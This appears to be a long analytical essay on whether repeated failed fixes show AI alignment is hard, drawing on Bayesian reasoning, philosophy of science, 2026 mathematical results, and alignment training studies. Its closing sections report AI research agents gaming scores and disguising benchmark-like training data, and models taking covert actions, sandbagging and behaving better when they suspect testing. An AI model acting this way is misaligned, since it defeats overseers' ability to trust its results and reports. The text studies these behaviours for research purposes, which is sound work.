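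Stone and colleagues made one map of likely locations by assuming that both beacons had failed. The 2011 search started in the middle of the most probable area and quickly found the wreckage. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that the searchers would have missed it again if they had ruled out the area because somebody had already searched it.

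### When more failures make the case weaker

A long run of agreement should sometimes lower confidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a Roman pot found in Britain that is equally likely to have been made there or in Italy. A laboratory can test the pot for a trace element found in British clay, but the test gives the wrong answer 30 percent of the time. One percent of pots also come from workshops that added the element, and these test positive 90 percent of the time, wherever they were made.

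After five positive results and no negative ones, the pot is about 95 percent likely to be British. Each further positive result lowers that probability, which eventually falls back towards 50 percent. An ordinary British pot tests positive only 70 percent of the time, so it should have tested negative at least once by now. The longer the unbroken run of positives, the more it suggests that the pot is contaminated.

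Gunn and colleagues find the same pattern in police line-ups. Using error rates from experiments with witnesses, they calculate that if one line-up in a hundred is badly biased against the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95 percent certain. If one in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. They connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which defendants went free if every judge found them guilty of a capital crime.

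In the simple model of failed fixes, the ratio levels off instead of falling because every attempt fails if the world is hard or the search is broken. But Yudkowsky and Soares believe that alignment has a solution, so the hard world should contain some working fixes. Suppose each attempt in a sound search has a 1 percent chance of finding a fix in the hard world and a 10 percent chance in the easy world, and that the search has an even chance of being broken in either. The ratio then rises to about 1.7 after thirty failures and falls to 1.1 after two hundred. By then, a sound search would probably have found a fix even in the hard world, so two hundred failures mostly suggest that the search is broken.

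This is awkward for a theorist who emphasises the number of failures. If any working fixes exist, a very long unbroken run of failures is a reason to check whether the standard for accepting fixes is too strict.

### Which numbers the two sides dispute

The theorists and their critics can agree on the formula but reach very different conclusions. The table starts from the basic case, in which twenty independent attempts each have a 10 percent chance of success in the easy world and the search accepts every fix that works.

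| Change to the basic case | Who has reason to make it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | A theorist who trusts the search | 8.2 |
| The attempts repeat four ideas | Critics of MIRI's model of an agent | 1.5 |
| Each attempt had a 1% chance of producing a working fix | Christiano, who doubts MIRI's research ability | 1.2 |
| The search has a 50% chance of being unable to accept anything | Critics of the worst-case standard | 1.8 |
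| The attempts repeat four ideas and the search has that 50% chance | Someone who accepts both criticisms | 1.2 |

Christiano's complaint that people have done little work concerns both n and p. The charge that theorists write off whole lines of research after one version fails also concerns n, because theorists who do this are counting one attempt as many.

Both sides can be partly right because these numbers differ between searches. MIRI's search for a shutdown button is only weak evidence that alignment is hard, mainly because MIRI tried few independent ideas (n), although a working button would have had a good chance of being accepted. ARC's contest drew far more proposals, even allowing for overlap, but it is also weak evidence, mainly because nobody knows whether its judges would have recognised a real solution (a).

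Adding the two together helps less than it would if their weaknesses were unrelated. They are partly related, because Christiano and MIRI's researchers have discussed the same problems for years and the contest's entrants had read ARC's report. In *Realism and the absence of rivals*, Dellsén argues that the chance of a scientific theory having undiscovered rivals depends crucially on social and historical factors, such as how scientists organise their communities. The same is presumably true of undiscovered fixes. A community in which people earn respect by showing that proposals fail will probably try fewer strange ideas, and abandon them sooner, than one that rewards people for developing such ideas.

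### The no-alternatives argument

Philosophers of science have studied an inference similar to the theorists'. Physicists have no practical way to test string theory, which is an attempt to describe gravity and the other forces of nature in a single theory, but some trust it partly because decades of work have produced no good rival. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) proved that a failure to find rivals can raise the probability that a theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.

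Their proof works through the number of possible rivals, which nobody knows. If there are few, scientists are more likely to find none, and the theory they already have is more likely to be adequate. The theorem has five conditions:

1. For somebody who already knew how many rivals exist, the news that scientists haven't found one would make no difference to how far they believe the theory.
2. The number of rivals is independent of the difficulty of the search, which includes everything else that affects whether scientists find one, such as their cleverness and their computers.
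3. Additional rivals never make it more likely that scientists find none, and additional difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. Additional rivals never make the theory more likely to be adequate.
5. For at least two numbers of rivals that are both possible, the smaller number makes the theory strictly more likely to be adequate and, at some possible level of difficulty, makes it strictly more likely that scientists find nothing.

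The proof compares every pair of possible numbers of rivals. In each pair, the smaller number makes both an empty search and an adequate theory at least as likely as the larger one does. By the last condition, it makes both strictly more likely in at least one pair. Summing over all the pairs shows that an empty search and an adequate theory are positively correlated, so learning that the search was empty raises the probability that the theory is adequate. Dawid and colleagues extended the result to allow for infinitely many rivals, as long as nobody is certain that there are infinitely many.

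Suppose a theory has either no rivals or four, with equal probability. It is 80 percent likely to be adequate if it has none and 20 percent likely if it has four. There is also an even chance that the problem is too difficult for today's scientists. If the four rivals exist, scientists who can handle the problem will certainly find one, while scientists who can't will miss all four 80 percent of the time. Finding nothing raises the probability that the theory is adequate from 50 to 63 percent, but it raises the probability that the problem is too difficult slightly more, from 50 to 64 percent.

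Dawid and colleagues recognise that their theorem shows that a failed search for alternatives supports the theory, but not that it supports the theory more than it supports the idea that the scientists weren't good enough to find any. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the theorem can't guarantee more than negligible support. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the starting probabilities needed for significant support are plausible in a successful research field.

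### What carries over to failed fixes

The argument applies to alignment if working fixes take the place of rival theories. If there are few working fixes, researchers are likely to find none, so finding none supports the claim that there are few. This requires only the first half of the original argument, not the further inference that some scientific theory is true.

That spares them the objection in van Basshuysen (2015), *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*. Van Basshuysen asks why the probability of a theory should depend on how many rivals it has. A lottery ticket is more likely to win when there are fewer tickets, but scientists don't pick theories the way people pick lottery tickets. Anyone who rejects this dependence has no reason to accept the proof.

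Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample with ten equally likely hypotheses, five of which imply some background claim. Ruling out one of those five makes the background claim less likely, which supposedly lowers the probability of the other four, even though they now have fewer rivals. But this counts the same evidence twice. Under ordinary probability theory, the probability of each of the nine remaining hypotheses rises to one ninth, which already lowers the probability of the background claim from one half to four ninths. The counterexample therefore fails, although the more general objection doesn't depend on it.

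The objection would matter again if MIRI's researchers used the failed fixes to support their own explanation of why fixes fail. The failures might show that working fixes are rare without showing that goal-directed planning makes them rare.

Researchers may have failed because they weren't good enough. That explanation undermines an argument for string theory, but in alignment it can itself be a reason to expect no solution in time, as a shortage of effort can. It doesn't help MIRI's case if only MIRI's own researchers weren't good enough. The failures also don't help if theorists rejected fixes that would have worked, because developers could still use those fixes.

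*No alternative to proliferation* (2017) makes the more directly applicable criticism that people who say a theory has no rivals have already decided what counts as one. They may have required a certain kind of mathematics or excluded ideas that nobody has developed very far. Their conclusion is only as sound as those decisions, and using it as a further argument for the theory distracts people from examining them. Dropping one of the requirements often produces new candidates.

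In alignment, the worst-case standard is one such requirement, and so was the assumption that an AI's preferences must be complete. Thornley dropped that assumption and proposed a new candidate fix, though it has drawbacks of its own. The paper's remark about undeveloped ideas also applies to fixes. A year-old proposal from one person will usually have more gaps than a programme that many people have worked on for decades, perhaps only because nobody has had time to fill them.

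Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, suggests a way to tell whether a theory has no known rivals because few exist or because scientists weren't good enough to find them. If earlier theories in the same field also had no known rivals, and experiments later confirmed most of them, the scientists were probably good at judging whether rivals existed. Particle physicists had such a record to support their trust in the Higgs mechanism during the decades before the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) also treats the possibility of rivals that nobody has thought of as the obvious weakness of arguing from a lack of known rivals, and says this argument needs support from at least one other kind.

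*No alternative to proliferation* points out that a useful record of a method must include its failures as well as its successes, because what matters is how often the method was right. For alignment, that record would have to list the times theorists concluded from failed attempts that working fixes were rare, and what happened later. Nobody can compile such a record for fixes to a superintelligence until a superintelligence exists. Dawid and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in philosophy, where the absence of rival theories might be evidence for a theory, but nobody can measure how strong that evidence is, because philosophical theories have no record of experimental tests.

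### The starting odds

A likelihood ratio only multiplies the odds someone had before seeing the evidence. With the ratio of 1.8 from twenty failures and a half-trusted search, someone who started out 20 percent sure that alignment is hard should end up 31 percent sure, and someone who started at 80 percent should end up at 88. They still disagree almost as much as before, and most of the second person's confidence does not come from the failures.

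Christiano points out that people took up alignment because it is important, which is a reason to start with a fairly high probability that it is hard. Exam writers make sure that their questions have answers, but in alignment, as he puts it in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, there is "no one ensuring that the game is 'fair'". The success rate of ordinary research is therefore too optimistic a guide. But this only justifies dropping a favourable assumption, not concluding that important problems are usually insoluble. People have solved many that they took up out of need.

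The starting odds must also leave out the failures, or the failures will be counted twice. Yudkowsky was worried about alignment ten years before MIRI began its main technical programme, so he had other reasons for thinking it a serious problem. Anyone who finds those reasons convincing can use them to set the starting odds, but can't then attribute the resulting pessimism to the failed fixes.

This matters for the draft sentence that called intuitions from the failed fixes the real reason for MIRI's particularly strong confidence. Going from even odds to 99 percent takes a likelihood ratio of 99. With p at 0.1 and a perfect search, that would require 44 independent failures. The chance that the search was unable to accept any fix would also have to be less than about 1 percent. Few people outside MIRI would put that chance so low, so confidence this strong has to come mainly from the starting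 odds or from the diagnosis of why the fixes failed.

### What the model leaves out

The values of p, a and q here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The limit of 1/q doesn't depend on p, but the other results do. Uncertainty about p also weakens the evidence. If someone thinks p in the easy world is equally likely to be 10 percent or 3 percent, twenty failures with a perfect search give a ratio of about 3 instead of 8.2.

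The model also treats p as constant. If researchers learn from each failure, later attempts are more likely to succeed, so their failure should count for more. But if researchers try their best ideas first, later failures should count for less. If the search sometimes accepts bad fixes, an unbroken run of failures still gives the same ratio, as long as the search accepts every good fix and accepts bad ones equally often in both worlds.

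A more serious omission is partial success. Recording quantilizers or Thornley's POST agents as failures ignores most of what can be learned from them. If each new proposal has smaller defects than the one before, the problem is probably becoming more tractable, even though the number of failures keeps growing.

Finally, a search's acceptance rate can be much lower for fixes that would merely work in practice than for fixes that would survive the worst case, so a single value of a can't describe it. Christiano focuses his research on cases where almost everything works out badly, but he thinks much of humanity's chance of survival comes from easier worlds.

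## Long-unsolved problems in mathematics and computer science as a test

For decades, mathematicians and computer scientists have drawn conclusions from failed searches, and in 2026 AI systems settled many of the questions involved. These cases let us check such conclusions against proofs.

### Failure as a working assumption

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, introduces the P versus NP problem with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Anyone can quickly check a proposed group, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every possible group. Tens of thousands of other problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, are equivalent to this one, so a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all, and P would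 equal NP.

Fortnow firmly believes that no such method exists, though he admits this isn't a proof. The failures behind his belief are better evidence of difficulty than MIRI's failures. People in many fields attacked their own versions of the problem, often without knowing that the versions were equivalent, so the attempts were numerous and fairly independent. A fast method would also have been easy to recognise, because anyone could run it.

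Researchers have also failed to prove that P and NP differ, but that failure is evidence that their tools are too weak. Fortnow doesn't expect to live to see a proof by people or machines, because a proof would have to rule out every possible algorithm. A commenter replied that the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, must once have looked hopeless too, since a proof had to rule out every possible arrangement. People eventually found a proof using techniques that didn't exist when Kepler was alive.

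For most problems, nobody can prove hardness, so researchers assume that a few problems are hard and work out what follows. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) describes how a theory of hardness grew out of an apparent lack of progress. One of the theory's basic problems, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. Another is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, which takes about n³ steps for n points. After decades without a lower exponent for either problem, researchers adopted the hypothesis that none was possible. They then showed that many other problems must be hard if these two are.

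Fortnow defended the practice in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016). Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in the stronger assumptions, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon, so they were evidence of extreme difficulty. One example was edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one text into another. The argument that it can't be computed much faster rests on the strong exponential time hypothesis. Another example was finding good approximate solutions to a network problem called vertex cover, where the argument for difficulty rests on the Unique Games Conjecture. Ten years later, the strong exponential time hypothesis turned out to be false and the Unique Games Conjecture turned out to be true.

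### Assumptions that were false

In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published an algorithm that solves 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and the shortest-paths problem in about n^2.9995, so both hypotheses are false. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

The improvement is tiny. On a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1 percent of the steps, and halving the work would require a list of roughly 10^376 numbers. Even these figures ignore constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. They think the exponents can probably come down further, but so far anyone who took the long failure as a reason not to expect a usefully faster method has been right.

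The failure was a poorer guide to what researchers could achieve. The new algorithm adapts a matrix multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses an identity that Arnold Schönhage had published a year earlier. It skips the parts of the calculation that contribute nothing to the wanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried similar approaches with other identities, and those versions failed even though the idea was sound. Christiano had this pattern in mind when he complained about people writing off a line of research because particular versions fail.

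There had been some warning that the 3SUM hypothesis might be false, because researchers already knew very fast methods for 3SUM in a model of computation that counts only certain comparisons and ignores all other work. They knew nothing similar for satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by some assignment of true and false to its variables. Alman and Vassilevska Williams cited this difference as one sign that refuting the hypotheses about satisfiability might require other techniques. OpenAI refuted those hypotheses too, three weeks later.

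Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the exponential time hypothesis dates from 1999. The hypothesis holds that every algorithm for a standard form of satisfiability with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. The strong version makes a similar claim with a specific rate of growth. OpenAI's algorithm disproves both because its exponent grows slightly more slowly than n.

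The algorithm will make no noticeable difference on a computer. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

A simpler refutation appeared within a month, according to *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026). This suggests the answer was easier to find than 27 years of failure implied. But a simple argument is much easier to find once the result is known to be true, and for most of those years researchers had good reason to try to prove ETH instead of refuting it.

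### Assumptions that were true

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns how closely efficient methods can approximate the best solutions to optimisation problems. For many such problems, a standard technique, semidefinite programming, quickly finds a solution within a certain factor of the best one, and nobody had found an efficient method that does better. The conjecture implies that for a whole range of these problems, doing even slightly better is as hard as solving the problems in NP exactly. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that OpenAI has proved it. If P and NP differ, as nearly everyone believes, people failed to find better efficient methods for these problems because none exist.

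People had also failed for years to prove the conjecture, and many took that as a reason to doubt it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her and never doubted the conjecture. The eventual proof uses a completely new construction. So people had long failed to find better approximations because none existed, and had long failed to find the proof because it was beyond them.

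Another problem that was believed to be hard was proved hard in November. The determinant and the permanent are both sums calculated from a square grid of numbers, and they differ only in that the determinant gives half of its terms a minus sign. Computers calculate determinants quickly, but nobody had found a fast way to calculate permanents. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes a proof by Anthropic that any method built from additions and multiplications needs a number of operations that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. This is the algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, but it doesn't settle P versus NP itself.

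Matrix multiplication shows how slow progress can be mistaken for a sign that little improvement is possible. Between 1990 and August 2026, the best known exponent fell only from about 2.376 to 2.371, a rate that would have suggested it was near its limit. In October 2026, OpenAI lowered it to 2.25.

Bill Gasarch discusses what happened next in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog Gasarch writes with Fortnow. Gasarch had thought 2.37117 too ugly a number to be the true answer, and 2.25 pretty enough. If nobody improved on 2.25 for a while ("perhaps 23 days or 35 days given current AI"), Gasarch was going to start believing it was optimal. It hadn't occurred to Gasarch that anyone would prove this, but OpenAI did in late November, for any method that uses only the four operations of arithmetic. Gasarch's sense of what a final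 answer looks like had been a better guide to the true answer than 36 years of almost no improvement.

Gasarch compares this with the ancient problem of dividing an angle into three equal parts with a ruler and compass. For a long time people "knew", correctly, that it was impossible, although they had no proof and no idea what a proof of impossibility would look like.

### Linear programming

A linear program is the problem of finding the best outcome under a set of simple constraints, such as the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. As Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, efficient algorithms for this have long existed, but the number of arithmetic steps grew with the number of digits in the data. Researchers wanted a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose step count depends only on the number of variables and constraints. In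 November 2026, OpenAI found one. Researchers had failed for decades because of their own limits, even though such an algorithm existed.

On the same day, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns flat-sided shapes in many dimensions. The conjecture held that you can always walk along the edges of such a shape from one corner to another in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, recalls leading a public online collaboration in 2010 that failed to prove or disprove it. Kalai's other collaboration, in 2015 and 2016, failed to prove the sunflower conjecture, which OpenAI has now proved. Similar group efforts had thus failed on both a false conjecture and a true one.

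Experts were divided about the Hirsch conjecture, and according to Huiberts most wouldn't have bet either way. That caution seems to have been right, because the smallest shape in OpenAI's disproof has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, and people could have examined small examples forever without finding one like it.

The conjecture matters because the simplex method, a popular way of solving linear programs, is usually described as a walk along the edges of such a shape. The disproof means that this textbook version can't always be fast. But working software adds tricks, such as slightly shifting the constraints, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that some versions with shifted constraints always run in polynomial time. Huiberts calls the edge-walking model "a gross oversimplification" and says the simplification makes the negative result possible. MIRI expects real-world complications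 only to add to the difficulties of its toy problems, but in this case a complication removed a difficulty.

| Problem | What people had failed to find | Whether it exists |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM and shortest paths | An algorithm with a lower exponent | Yes, but only slightly lower so far |
| Satisfiability | An algorithm that beats exponential time | Yes, with no gain on any formula a computer could hold |
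| Problems covered by Unique Games | Better approximations | No, unless P = NP |
| Permanent | A short algebraic calculation | No |
| Matrix multiplication | An exponent well below 2.37 | Yes, 2.25, which arithmetic methods can't beat |
| Linear programming | A strongly polynomial algorithm | Yes |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | A proof or a counterexample | A counterexample, in a vast number of dimensions |

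Repeated failure to find a solution was an unreliable guide to whether one existed. It was a better guide to whether a practical solution existed, since none of the new algorithms for 3SUM, shortest paths or satisfiability is useful yet. But practical methods can also work well while the theoretical question stays open or has a discouraging answer. People solved linear programs for decades without a strongly polynomial algorithm. Computational Complexity makes the same point about P and NP, which could differ even though existing software works well on the cases people care about. Similarly, an alignment method could fail in the worst case but still work on the systems that developers build.

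### Thirty-two problems in six months

Individual cases are easy to cherry-pick. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) instead ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most resolved in any one year was four.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much evidence a long failure provides. Suppose that all hundred problems have an answer that somebody could find and prove, and that people have a 1 percent chance of settling each one every year, slightly above the actual pace before 2026. Each problem would then have a 71 percent chance of staying open for all 34 years. A problem's staying open that long would therefore favour the view that nobody can ever settle it by a ratio of only 1/0.71, or about 1.4.

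At the pace of the past six months, a problem with a findable answer had about a 68 percent chance of staying open, which gives a ratio of about 1.5. So half a year of failure at the new pace is slightly stronger evidence that a problem is hard than the previous 34 years of failure. The calculation treats all the problems as equally hard, which they aren't, and assumes that somebody seriously tried each of them. But it shows why effort matters so much, since able people can work on a problem for a generation and still leave its difficulty largely unknown.

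The count has limits as evidence about alignment. Mathematicians count a problem as resolved whether the answer is yes or no, so the 32 cases show that long-unsolved questions can often be settled, but not that the answer is usually the one people hoped for. Famous problems with exact statements are also unusually good targets for AI.

The success rate on a longer list was much lower. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and that its October 6 release covered 372 of them. The model fully solved 63 percent of those 372, they report, and solved special cases of another 27 percent. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, also stresses that the model failed on more than 90 percent of the problems it tried.

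Those failures are weak evidence of how hard the problems are. The model spent an average of about three hours of ordinary computing on each published result. One of the October papers proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are spaced, by ruling out exceptions in part of the region where they could have been. djbinder notes that, six weeks later, an Anthropic employee working with Claude proved the full hypothesis.

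Some of the solutions used existing tools. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Others needed a different method. One problem was to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. It had seen little progress since 2018, when a computer-assisted search for hard-to-colour networks of points showed that four colours aren't enough. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, at first assumed that OpenAI had ruled out five colours by finding a larger network. Instead, it had proved that any such five-colouring could be turned into a better-behaved one, and that no five-colouring of the better-behaved kind exists.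 Further searches for networks might have kept failing indefinitely without revealing anything about the new approach.

### Whether theory problems usually give way

Christiano is optimistic about worst-case alignment partly because he thinks people surprisingly often either solve theoretical problems or learn why they can't. He says worst-case alignment could turn out to be as hard as P versus NP, but that problems that hard are rare, and that even with P versus NP people have learned something about why hardness is so difficult to prove.

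The events of 2026 mostly support him. Many famous problems were solved, and some of the solutions, including those for matrix multiplication and Unique Games, showed exactly what had blocked earlier attempts. But "surprisingly often" is vague, and older figures are less encouraging. Of 144 conjectures with known dates on a Wikipedia list, 60 had been settled by January 2012. AI Impacts, which has considered using such records to predict how long theoretical problems in AI will take, warns that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it. People may also remember conjectures because they were especially hard, which would bias the record the other way.

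Christiano's claim also gives no timescale. The exponential time hypothesis stood for 27 years, and a similar delay would not reassure anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years. AI systems now shorten such delays, but they also bring dangerous AI closer.

A clear picture of why something can't be done may also be wrong. Biologists compare the structures of RNA molecules using a measure called tree edit distance, and the best general algorithms for it took about n³ steps. Researchers thought they couldn't do substantially better, because they had proved that a substantially faster algorithm would also speed up the shortest-paths problem, which they assumed was impossible. The proof was correct, but a substantially faster shortest-paths algorithm has since been found. It also speeds up tree edit distance, because researchers had proved that a substantial speedup for shortest paths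 would carry over.

If Christiano finds no algorithm, he hopes for a general account of impossibility. That account could have the same weakness if it depended on an unproved premise, such as one about what neural networks learn. It would still be useful, because people would know which premise to attack.

### A judge that can say yes

Mathematicians had a great advantage over alignment theorists in all these cases, because a program called Lean can check every step of a formal proof and accepts a correct one regardless of who or what wrote it. The chance that a search can't accept any solution caps the likelihood ratio, but that cap hardly applies when proofs can be checked this way.

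Moshkovitz found the paper containing the Unique Games proof almost impossible to read without help from an AI. Much of it didn't seem to make sense to her, and it relied on earlier work without explaining how it avoided known obstacles. She described its central construction as "some alien craziness". Lean accepted the proof, but if acceptance had depended on whether experts found it plausible, they might well have rejected it or left it unread.

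A breaker who examines an alignment proposal can rely only on the kind of judgement Moshkovitz used. A strange new design that works might look much like one that doesn't, and the breaker has no program that can tell them apart.

Even in mathematics, someone has to make sure that the formal statement Lean checks is the one people care about. Szeider did this for the exponential time hypothesis and found that the statement was right, though its bound was slightly weaker than the one in OpenAI's paper. For most alignment problems, nobody has written a formal statement, and writing one may take most of the effort.

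Failure to find a solution isn't conclusive, even when any proposed solution can be checked perfectly. Anyone could have checked a faster algorithm for 3SUM at any time in the past forty years, but such algorithms were too rare for people to come across one, and people wrongly concluded that none existed.

### Defences for image classifiers

Research on image classifiers is closer to alignment research, because some people propose fixes to a learning system and others try to break them. Changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers have proposed many defences, and anyone can test one by attacking it and counting the classifier's mistakes.

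In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten methods of detecting altered pictures and got past all ten. In 2018, they and Anish Athalye examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven shared a flaw, and the team broke six of those completely and one partly. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke another thirteen. In all, thirty of the thirty-two methods failed, but they aren't a fair sample because Tramèr's team chose its thirteen partly for teaching purposes.

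The main defence that held up was adversarial training, which teaches a classifier using altered pictures as well as ordinary ones. The best-known version, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, correctly labelled a little under half of the attacked pictures from a standard collection of small images. Later versions had passed 70 percent by 2024. Another approach, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 that it has a mathematical guarantee against sufficiently small changes, whatever method the attacker uses to find them.

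Anyone who predicted from the early failures that the next clever defence would probably break would have been right nearly every time. It would have been wrong to conclude that nothing works, though the fixes that survived are partial and the problem remains unsolved. The record also gives some support to the theorists' suspicious habits, because the inventors of the thirty broken defences had mostly tested them and believed they worked, and it took a determined breaker to show otherwise. But these breakers had to produce an actual picture that fooled the classifier, rather than just argue that one might exist.

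### AI and the formal problems of alignment

A natural next step would be to give AI systems the problems that alignment theorists have managed to state exactly. MIRI's declared successes, such as logical induction, came from human researchers in 2016 or earlier. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have announced an AI solution to a formal problem that alignment theorists posed and left open. It isn't clear that anyone has seriously tried, so the lack of an announced solution is almost no evidence of how hard those problems are.

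The shutdown button problem is the obvious candidate for this test. Once someone has settled how much performance the agent may give up to keep its helpers obedient, a researcher could ask a model either to design an agent that meets the five requirements set out in 2015 or to prove that none can. Another possible target is ARC's matching sampling principle, a conjecture about random networks, once ARC has settled the details.

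If such systems failed to solve the shutdown problem after thousands of varied attempts, with a proof checker to verify any proposed solution, that would be much stronger evidence of difficulty than MIRI's workshops provided. If they succeeded, developers would know what kind of agent to aim for, but would still need a way to train one.

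## Fixes tried on working AI models

Researchers can test whether a training method changes an AI's behaviour by training a model with it and counting how often the model misbehaves. The test doesn't require people to agree that a hypothetical failure is plausible, and it can show either that the method helps or that it doesn't. Since 2025, researchers have tested fixes this way for failures ranging from flattery to sabotaging a shutdown script.

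### An automated search for fixes

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten failures in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, which here meant saying under pressure something the model knows to be false, as well as sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), power-seeking, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals).

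Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents used the scores to decide what to try next. Chen and colleagues barred the agents from training on benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model, and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

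A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's performance and perfection. For example, a method that made a model honest 90 percent of the time, up from 60 percent, closed three quarters of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks so that a method had to improve every one to score above zero. This is stricter than an ordinary average, but a good method can still pass.

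According to Anthropic, the AI company where much of the work took place, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. They closed an average of 85 percent of the gap for deception over several runs. They made less progress on sycophancy, where the full team of agents closed only 23 to 29 percent of the gap in side experiments.

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also nearly always helped in longer conversations where another AI invented new situations to provoke the bad behaviour. But when the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. These results give some support to Armstrong's hope that a robot could learn the general rule behind a varied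 list of prohibitions, though only for rules that small models can learn.

The fixes also made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points out of 100 in five of them. The check for damage did not flag these drops because it used too few test questions to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents had the advantage of making about 150 scored attempts at each failure and learning from the results, while the people had to submit an idea without testing it. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' results. On deception, the human ideas closed 20 percent of the gap on average, but the best of them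 came much closer to the agents' result.

The human results are more relevant to the theorists' argument than the agents' victory. On three of the seven failures, no human idea improved every benchmark and passed the check for damage. Agents that could measure their mistakes made progress on all three within hours, but someone who saw only the human proposals might have concluded from able people's repeated failures that the problems were hard. So people can repeatedly fail to find a fix even when a day of trial and error would bring progress. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that nobody will get a day of trial and error with a superintelligence.

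Chen and colleagues also tried a harder case, in which a weaker AI corrected a slightly stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65 percent of the gap, using about 2,400 examples. The fully trained, released Opus 4.8 reached 72 percent. These figures cover only the ten failures, and Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of test that produced the final score.

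A monitoring model caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score, but some agents tried to disguise training data that imitated a benchmark. The agents often described their cheating in their written reasoning, which made it easy to catch. Chen and colleagues warn that an AI more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring or hide its cheating better.

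### Training against covert behaviour

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AIs for deception, reported an attempt to train AI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, written principles against such behaviour and trained them to reason about the principles before acting. Across 26 tests that differed from the training and covered more than 180 situations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini.

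That is roughly a thirtyfold reduction, but at 0.4 percent, an AI that faced a million such situations would still act covertly about 4,000 times. The tests were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so they are weak evidence of the rate in ordinary use.

A bigger complication is that the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The models behaved better when the researchers edited the reasoning to strengthen this suspicion, and worse when they removed it. The researchers could not rule out that the suspicion explained part of the improvement.

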